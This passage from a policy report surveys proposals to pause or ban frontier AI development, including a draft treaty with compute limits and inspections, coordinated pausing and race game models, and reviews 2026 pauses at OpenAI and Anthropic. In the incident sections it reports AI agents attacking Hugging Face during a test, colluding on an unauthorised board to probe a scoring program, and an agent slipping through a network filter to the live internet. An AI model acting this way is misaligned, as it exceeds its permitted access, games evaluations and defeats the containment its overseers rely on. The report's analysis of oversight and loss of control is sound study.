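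Toner thinks restrictions on AI chips are useless for keeping a fixed level of capability from a terrorist working from a basement, but more realistic for limiting who can build the enormous computing clusters that frontier models currently require. Such limits would take effect before a dangerous system exists and anyone has to defend against it.

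## What would a pause or ban require, and is the argument for it sound?

Most plans for a pause or ban rely on limiting computing power. Their main target is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. The argument for stopping its development runs as follows:

1. If a superintelligent system escapes human control, people may get no second attempt.
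2. Nobody knows a method that would assure control of such a system.
3. AI capabilities are growing faster than researchers' understanding of how to control them.
4. Development should therefore stop until the second premise is no longer true.

The first premise is that loss of control differs from harms that people could survive and learn from. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out this premise in a draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive even AI-enabled wars and biological weapons, but not systems capable of permanently disempowering people.

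To support the second premise, Scher and colleagues point out that developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody can set those numbers by hand to give the model a chosen goal. Developers still can't reliably stop models from lying to users or users from getting around the safeguards. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems in more capable systems.

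The third premise is the hardest to check. Researchers have many tests of what models can do but no comparable measure of how well anyone understands them, so the claim that capabilities are growing faster than understanding remains a judgement.

Even if all three premises are true, stopping could still be a mistake. The argument also requires that governments can enforce a halt, that researchers would use the time to find a method of control, and that the reduction in risk would outweigh the harm done by halting. Scher and colleagues treat even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable. The planner in Jones's economic model would accept a larger chance under some assumptions about the value of wealth, so whether a halt is justified depends on more than the probability of extinction.

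A halt also might not produce the missing method. Researchers could go on studying existing models, but not more capable ones. Some developers hope to have AI systems do much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to trust with it.

### Six months, or until it is safe

The best-known call for a pause asked for much less than this argument supports. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter urging developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explain that it did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already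 on the market. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Quebec research institute Bengio founded, quotes the letter's complaint about an "out-of-control race" between developers. Six months might be enough to agree on some safety rules, but it would not make the second premise false unless a solution were already close.

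Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, and their companies went on building more capable models. People can evidently take the danger seriously without accepting that development should stop.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, fits the argument better. It calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The length of this pause is unknown, because the statement gives conditions for ending it but doesn't specify who would decide whether they are met. By July 2026 it had more than 71,000 signatures. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*,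 its signatories were the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from both left and right.

Campaigners have since pressed for similar policies. PauseAI, a protest movement that began in 2023, wants an international pause until people can build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. Miotti, writing for his campaign group ControlAI in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, argues that pacing would do nothing about the danger. That claim is too strong if safety research is productive enough, as in Gan's model. Miotti also welcomes a bill that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026 to ban superintelligence in Britain and commit the government to seeking a worldwide ban.

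That September, Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’* that David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, also thinks pacing is inadequate. After the American midterm elections, Krueger (2026) argued in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that voters want a pause on AI itself and that governments can stop its development if they target the chips.

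Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, reached a similar position for a different reason. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he used to favour narrow technical rules but now wants "a more blunt intervention" because companies blocked those rules for years. He proposes an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures. Companies could still sell access to existing models, and would use the pause to make them more secure and help repair critical infrastructure.

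### One design, step by step

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty to enforce such a halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries. At first they would be the only two members of its Executive Council, and each would hold a veto. A technical body under the council would run inspections.

The treaty limits the number of computing operations that anyone may use to train a model:

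| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of existing models, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold at which California's SB 53 applies. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 Chinese model that used about three times as much computing. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody can say in advance how much training would produce a dangerous system. People could keep using existing models.

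To enforce the limit, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared facility and register it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. A cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster would be of limited use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find data centers with 100,000 chips, but they say clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find.

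Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data center. This is feasible because production is concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential to producing them.

At the declared facilities, inspectors would check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. They could use cameras, measure power consumption, or connect the chips with cables too slow for training. If they still couldn't tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off. A country that suspected a secret facility elsewhere could ask for a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve these inspections unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. The draft partly compensates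 by having both countries gather their own intelligence and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

The fourth part of the treaty restricts research. According to Scher and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls to about a third each year as methods improve. If this continued, inspectors who started by monitoring clusters of 16 chips would have to monitor clusters of about five after one year and two after two years, and within three years even a single chip would be over the limit. The treaty would therefore prohibit work on more efficient training, on training spread across scattered computers, and on better AI chips. Members would also have to prohibit publishing or teaching such work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also warns that limits on computing alone would let progress continue through data and algorithms, but it leaves open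 which research to prohibit.

The boundary between permitted and prohibited research is a serious problem. The treaty permits work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, but a better training method discovered by medical researchers may improve general-purpose models too. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make monitoring practical. They admit that a few people developing a new kind of AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

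A country accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, demand that the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project, seize the hardware, or bomb the data center. Members would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters first, and others could still attack it if it resumed prohibited work.

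Scher and colleagues cite sabotage and air strikes against Iran's nuclear programme and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons. If the United States or China broke the treaty, the other would have to let the violation continue or risk a nuclear war, despite any promise not to retaliate. The treaty is therefore best at stopping weaker countries and at assuring the two strongest that neither is cheating, but it provides no good way to respond if one of them cheats openly.

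The halt might last for decades. Before lifting it, Scher and colleagues would want years of demonstrated success by safety researchers, agreement that their methods work, and strong controls on misuse. They concede that governments lacked the political will for any of this in 2025, and suggest starting with hotlines and information exchanges. But the design gets weaker with time. In August 2025 they saw little sign that existing models could substantially advance AI research on their own. Once models can, inspectors will have to check what people use them for as well as who is training new ones, which requires far more intrusive monitoring.

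### Stopping when a test fails

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a much narrower halt. Developers would test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it, keep it from release and notify the other developers, who would stop work on similar models. All the developers would restrict access to similar models already in use and hold back related research. The developer of the failed model would then isolate it, work out why it failed and add safeguards. Work would resume when the models met agreed safety thresholds.

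Developers could do this voluntarily under public pressure, or commit to it in an agreement. They could also all hire the same auditor, who would tell the others when one developer's model failed a test. In the strictest version, the law would require both the tests and the pause.

This scheme resembles an if-then commitment that covers a whole industry. It removes one reason to hide a bad result, because a company that reports a dangerous model doesn't fall behind if its rivals have to stop too. It also doesn't restrict development until a model fails a test, whereas the treaty restricts it immediately. Competition law is an obstacle because it generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Alaga and Schuett think a shared auditor might avoid part of that problem.

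Much depends on what counts as failure. Alaga and Schuett want a high threshold because pausing is so intrusive, but they don't specify the level, and a higher threshold makes it easier to miss a dangerous model. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that companies should pause on finding "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Because of the word "sufficiently", experts could agree with that statement and still disagree about when to pause.

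A system also can't fail a test until somebody has built it. That may be soon enough if the danger is that the model would help people make biological weapons, because the developer can keep it from the public. It may be too late to prevent loss of control, since a system can escape during the test, as OpenAI's agents did. Anyone who fully accepts the first premise will therefore want to stop before a test is failed, while people who trust the tests will see no need for the treaty.

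### Lost benefits and stored-up progress

One objection to a long halt is that people would lose the benefits of better AI. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that they might lose them for good. Recent progress depends on enormous investment, which depends on market sentiment, so a pause would probably turn into a long slump that would be hard to reverse. wolajacy writes that "if no one builds it, everyone dies" and considers a future without superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

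Supporters of a pause answer that people would keep existing models and could still develop narrow ones. The treaty's technical body could also allow large training runs for medicine or self-driving cars. These exceptions would reduce the loss, but if more capable general-purpose models would have sped up medical research, some patients who might have lived would still die during the pause.

Another objection is that chips and algorithms would improve during a pause, so AI would advance suddenly when it ended. Suppose governments banned only the biggest training runs for two years, while methods became three times as efficient each year and developers doubled their stock of chips. The first run after the pause could then match one 18 times as large as the last run before it. Developers would make several years of progress in one step, with less chance to notice problems along the way.

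The treaty deals with this by restricting research and letting the council cap chip production. Milder pauses, such as the six-month one proposed in the 2023 letter or a halt to only the biggest training runs, are easier to accept but more exposed to this objection, because they leave at least part of the build-up in place.

Critics can't easily make the strongest version of both objections. If investors abandon AI during a pause, few companies will be buying chips to stockpile, whereas continued buying would mean the industry hasn't collapsed and can resume its work later.

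### Surveillance and concentrated power

Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said on the same panel as Hendrycks that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". This is an exaggeration if inspectors only watch data centers. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, and people who live near them keep their privacy.

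His warning applies better to the limits on research. Governments would have to question scientists, follow their careers and punish some of them for what they publish. Scher and colleagues accept that this is normally a bad idea but think the alternative is worse. They argue that if methods kept improving, governments would eventually need to monitor home computers, which would be morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. The treaty is meant to confine surveillance to a small profession, but it does so only as long as the research ban works.

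The treaty also gives the United States and China a great deal of power. Amendments bind every member once both countries agree to them, and either could keep the halt in place by refusing to raise the limits. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, with little public oversight. This comparison is fair for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who doesn't will see two powerful governments gaining authority over science everywhere to prevent a danger that may never arise.

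### A single chokepoint

In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan make a broader case against nonproliferation. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. They have had some success because a bomb needs material that is hard to obtain, such as enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such physical bottleneck in AI. The main techniques are public, and other countries can match the best models within months. A policy that depends on a single bottleneck could fail if one discovery made training cheap, and the damage would be greater if society had relied on the policy and neglected its defenses.

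Kapoor and Narayanan also expect the restrictions to grow. Controls on chip exports delay access only briefly while anyone can download a capable open-weight model or pay to use a better one online. To keep the capability scarce, governments would next have to license models, then restrict open-weight releases, and perhaps limit where researchers may travel. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such measures where the restrictions would stop. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

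Scher and colleagues' own figures support the prediction that controls must keep expanding. The research ban exists because limits on chips would otherwise need tightening every year. The treaty does specify where the controls would stop, but they include limits on publishing and teaching that many people would reject.

Kapoor and Narayanan's claim about bottlenecks is weaker for superintelligence, because they are mainly discussing misuse. A ban on training has to stop only those who can build enormous computing clusters, which Toner considers a more realistic aim. Very few factories can make the necessary chips, so chips are a real but temporary bottleneck.

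### Would rivals keep going?

The most common objection is that a country that pauses will lose to one that doesn't. Scher and colleagues largely agree. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Their proposed treaty therefore covers the whole world. The question is whether the two leading countries would have any reason to sign it.

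*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game in which two countries each choose to race or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so when W is 1 the loser gets nothing. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that its system escapes control, in which case both countries lose C.

Take two evenly matched countries with W at 1. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. In one of the paper's main cases, a country that races while the other pauses raises its chance to about 82%. Now suppose that loss of control is three times as bad as a safe win is good, so C is 3. The formulas in the paper then give a country these average results:

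| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| Race | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Each country does best to copy the other. If both pause, neither wants to start racing, but if both race, neither wants to be the only one to stop. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust. It is one of four, and which of them applies depends largely on C:

- Preemption: both countries race. With evenly matched countries, this happens when C is below about 1.6.
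- Trust: both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other. This covers values of C from about 1.6 to 8.9.
- Safe Harmony: both pause. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced.
- Subversion: the leader pauses and the country behind it races. This needs a gap between them. If the leader would win an equal contest 88% of the time, it happens when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Above that range, both pause.

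A pause is easier to sustain when the prize for winning is smaller. If W falls to 0.7, two evenly matched countries leave Preemption when C reaches about 0.8 and enter Safe Harmony when C reaches about 5.9. Greater uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence also makes a pause easier to sustain, because sprinting then adds less to a country's chance of winning.

In the model's Trust scenario, a treaty may need only inspections, since each country is willing to pause once it knows that the other has. In Preemption, each country would rather race even if it were certain that its rival had stopped, so inspections alone don't help, and a treaty would also need penalties large enough to make racing unattractive.

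But Roussel and colleagues assume that a pause would solve the problem of control, which favours pausing. In their game, a country can still win after both have paused, and its superintelligence is then perfectly safe. This is closer to a slow, careful race than to a ban. If a pause wouldn't solve the problem of control, it would be worth less than it appears in the table. The game also has only two players, who choose once, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a stable pause less likely.

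They argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 AI Safety Summit and the new safety institutes. These involve little sacrifice compared with giving up a technology that might decide which country is strongest. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised two of the cited calls to stop.

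In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) doubts that agreeing to a pause is as difficult as people assume. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all lead companies developing AI and say it poses a huge risk. She asks what would stop four people this powerful from agreeing to pause, getting others to cooperate and working out how to verify it. They would also need China's leader, but she sees no reason to assume that he would refuse to talk or that they have nothing he wants.

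Her short post doesn't answer these questions, but some have answers. Investors could replace a chief executive who stopped developing the company's main product, competition law restricts what rivals may agree on, and China has its own developers. But she is right that people often call a pause impossible without saying which step would fail. None of these obstacles makes a pause physically impossible, and governments could change competition law.

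Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* reports that Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined. A country in the Trust game would behave the same way. Even if every developer sincerely made this offer, they could all keep racing because each would be waiting for proof that the others will stop.

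## What happened when developers and governments tried to slow down?

Hassabis offered to slow down if others did. Anthropic pledged to do the same in June 2026, according to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. Between August and December, however, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of its work without waiting for rivals.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The change followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents between July 11 and 13, during a test of their skill at cyberattacks. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI found only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

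In a separate investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, nevertheless called on every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one chief executive's forecast, but his own company, Anthropic, had similar problems. In late July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly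 configured tests.

### What OpenAI stopped

On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning it used to prepare its latest models for release. In this kind of training, developers reward a model for completing tasks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. On September 3, six days after the hold ended, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed in its highest risk category for cyberattacks.

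The second pause began after an agent that OpenAI was training reached the live internet on September 20. Its task was to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. When the search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent wrote code to query other search engines. Those requests failed, but it then found a gap in the filter on the system that translates web addresses, and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company's admission that its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, had assumed the agent could not reach the live internet.

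OpenAI stopped that run and decided never to resume training the model involved. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. The pause would last until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tried harder to break its own defenses. It could still train weaker models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the company's second pause in three months. The first had ended 23 days before the new failure, so the extra time in August was not enough for OpenAI to isolate its agents reliably.

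It is unclear when the September pause ended. In a November 30 statement, OpenAI wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but did not quantify that cost or give a date for resuming work.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Shelving a release protects the public from misuse, but it doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model internally.

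### What Anthropic stopped

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the new policy no longer requires a pause when Anthropic has no significant lead over a competitor. A company in that position has the most to lose by pausing, which is also when a binding promise would be most useful.

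Anthropic did hold models back afterwards. Amodei later wrote that it had withheld Mythos from general release between February and June, giving up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Project Glasswing gave selected defenders access to the model from April. On August 31 the company disclosed that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks.

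Anthropic's most widely reported delay was to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns general abilities from a huge body of data. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that no particular incident had caused the delay. Amodei wanted to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend. He promised to extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough.

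Anthropic used the pause partly to reassign staff. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had moved from training and related teams to safety and similar work over several months, and that more than 100 others were following. Anthropic also began to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

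Sales and smaller research projects continued during the delay. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, ten days after Amodei first called for a slowdown, and two more models on November 9. It was also withholding some newer models from general release until it could better detect misuse.

### Who could check?

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, as Tech Trenches points out, or will see the training start. The company also decides for itself when its security is good enough. The best evidence for the delay is a prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26, before selling shares to the public. In it, the company told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to guard against theft of the weights. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches, a scathing critic, believes Anthropic moved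 something. The filing can't show whether the company would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

Embedded evaluators are meant to close this gap. They are outside experts who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, as some banking supervisors do in banks. They can examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product, and report incidents the company might prefer to keep quiet. Anthropic committed to this in September, and OpenAI promised to match it. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Brittney Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission that, in his company's long safety reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

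By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks the companies have not given evaluators everything they promised, because full access would expose trade secrets and be expensive and inconvenient.

Outsiders with only partial access have still learned things that a company might not have chosen to publicize. Anthropic let METR review internal data and interview staff, and in November METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI. Because the comparison covers a year, it doesn't show whether the measures Anthropic took after the summer slowed the company down, but any slowdown has to be measured against that faster pace.

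### From an open letter to a plan

Proposals for a joint slowdown appeared alongside these pauses. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, published in July, called for tools that could confirm a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. It also called on countries to build these tools together, Fortune (2026) reported.

Amodei repeated the letter's phrase in his September 2026 essay. He had thought the 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because researchers could learn little about deception or loss of control from the weak models of that time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By the time of the essay, he believed that current models were worth studying closely and that AI had begun to speed up AI research. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could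 greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Companies would first let evaluators work inside them. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law prevents rivals from cooperating. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify the other's compliance.

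Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into five principles for an American law on frontier companies:

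- Companies must assess the risks of each new frontier model when they begin training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before they sell it. They must also disclose serious incidents.
- Outside bodies must test frontier models, as he had proposed in June, and audit them. If the risk to the public is unacceptable, the government may block training and use inside the company as well as a release.
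- Frontier companies must admit embedded evaluators.
- A company must wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
- The government may block the training or deployment of models that reach a given capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The last principle could instead have been a cap on the computing power that companies devote to improving capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, favours such a cap over the capability thresholds that Amodei prefers. Lifland expects disputes whenever a regulator has to decide whether a model is safe enough, because the science of assessing these risks is immature. Inspectors could measure computing power more easily than safety, but a cap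 would restrict careful and careless companies alike.

Amodei also wants states to remain free to adopt stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they obey the law. His position on state law matters because a bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October, and one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it, including its treatment of state laws.

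### Sixty days, or fourteen

The waiting period, the newest idea in the plan, targets recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems helps build a more capable one. If a company immediately used every new model to build the next one, people might have little time to discover how the model behaved before it had shaped its successor. During the wait, researchers could examine the new model and use it for safety work, while capability research continued with older models.

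Anthropic adopted a shorter version of the waiting period as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much time such waits would gain if the company kept them or the law required them while AI took over AI research.

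| Wait | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are the middle values of wide ranges. The first row generously assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Even so, the wait Amodei wants in law would provide only a fraction of the year or two he hopes for. An agency could extend the wait, and his fifth principle might add more time.

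Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at the 14-day wait. In September he had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had likened Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. He roughly assumes that six more generations of models would bring AI to a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, but the real delay would be shorter because work with older models would continue throughout.

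The rule is also hard to police. Safety and security work is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. An embedded evaluator could look up which model a team had used, but would still have to judge whether, for example, making a model follow instructions more reliably was safety research or capabilities work.

Lifland estimates that postponing pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The delay is so short because researchers who keep working can begin in January with better methods than they would have had in November. Amodei calls the same six weeks "substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead over a rival but hardly slow progress at the frontier if the rival keeps going.

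### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's. It proposes limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become, which could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. It also proposes that companies have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main requirement would be that people can monitor what the model is doing.

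OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower score is better. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. OpenAI calls perplexity the closest approximation to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own results.

The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of one in 16. If the laboratory treats the word as one piece, the perplexity is 16. If it splits the word into two pieces, each with a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4, although the model has predicted the word equally well. Companies would have to agree on a common text and way of counting before they could use perplexity as a threshold.

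OpenAI's proposal is more ambitious than Amodei's in one respect, because it would cap the capabilities of even a perfectly aligned system. But it doesn't specify where the cap should be, what role governments would have, or what would happen to a company that ignored the limits. Amodei's proposal would give the government the power to stop a company.

### Washington and Beijing

Before the July attack, the US government had imposed the year's only compulsory halt among these cases. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security concerns that it did not define. To comply with the export controls, Anthropic suspended both models entirely for several weeks. The order restricted the use of existing models and did not limit how fast the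 company could build new ones, but it shows that an American administration can quickly take a frontier model off the market without a new law. Fortune described the administration as handling frontier models that summer with few rules and little transparency, which is a reason to adopt the clear procedures Amodei wants for any power to block a model.

President Trump was less willing to slow development. In mid-September he dismissed calls for guardrails, saying the only one AI needed was a strong, smart president. On September 29 he vowed never to "stifle" AI and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), the accord is voluntary and legally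 unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord may make outside scrutiny more common, and it includes companies that had made no such promise of their own. But it has no penalty for companies that ignore it, and controls and audits don't limit the speed of development.

Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by promoting his own bill. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

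China's leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI with Trump at a summit in September. Afterwards the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. The Chinese government confirmed the talks but called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". An incident channel could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. The channel doesn't require either country to slow down or accept inspections.

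Amodei calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, mainly because of China. He says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and also argues that its benefits are great and that developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. China's participation would remove the first objection but not the other two. Lifland disagrees with Amodei about safety. He thinks researchers need many years to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research now and use the time to seek an agreement.

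### Can developers slow down without a law?

The most hopeful reading of 2026 is that developers can slow down. OpenAI stopped training its best models within days of finding a fault, although competitors were free to continue. Anthropic postponed a major training run although no incident had forced it to. It had disclosed a delay in its prospectus and still raised about $81 billion in November, in the largest share offering on record. Its shares rose almost 16% on the day Amodei announced the six-week postponement, but funds that track a stock index had to buy them that day, so this is poor evidence that investors approve of caution. Zuckerberg's comments suggest that even an executive who opposes a joint slowdown may hold back a model.

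The other reading is that the pauses were too short and too private to count. Of those with a known length, only the pretraining delay stopped training for more than a few weeks, and Anthropic's other research continued during it. Each company chose what to stop and when to restart. OpenAI's September pause resembled the start of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, but other developers did not stop similar work.

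The evidence supports optimism about pauses for repairs. A developer that finds a gap in its defenses can tolerate a pause of a few weeks to fix it, and public embarrassment may be enough to make it do so. But slowing frontier development as a whole works only if competitors slow down too. OpenAI complained in November that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. This situation resembles Roussel and colleagues' Trust game. Embedded evaluators might provide some of the assurance companies lack about each other if every leading company admitted them and let them publish what they found.

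Amodei himself doesn't believe voluntary measures are enough, and says only a law can make the whole industry comply. Anthropic's decision in February supports his view, since the company abandoned its promise to pause when keeping it threatened to put the company behind competitors. Its later delays show that a company can be cautious without such a promise, but Anthropic is still free to stop being cautious whenever it likes. It will face a harder test in January 2027, when it must decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin training, after rivals have had six more weeks to catch up.

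## What have international climate agreements achieved?

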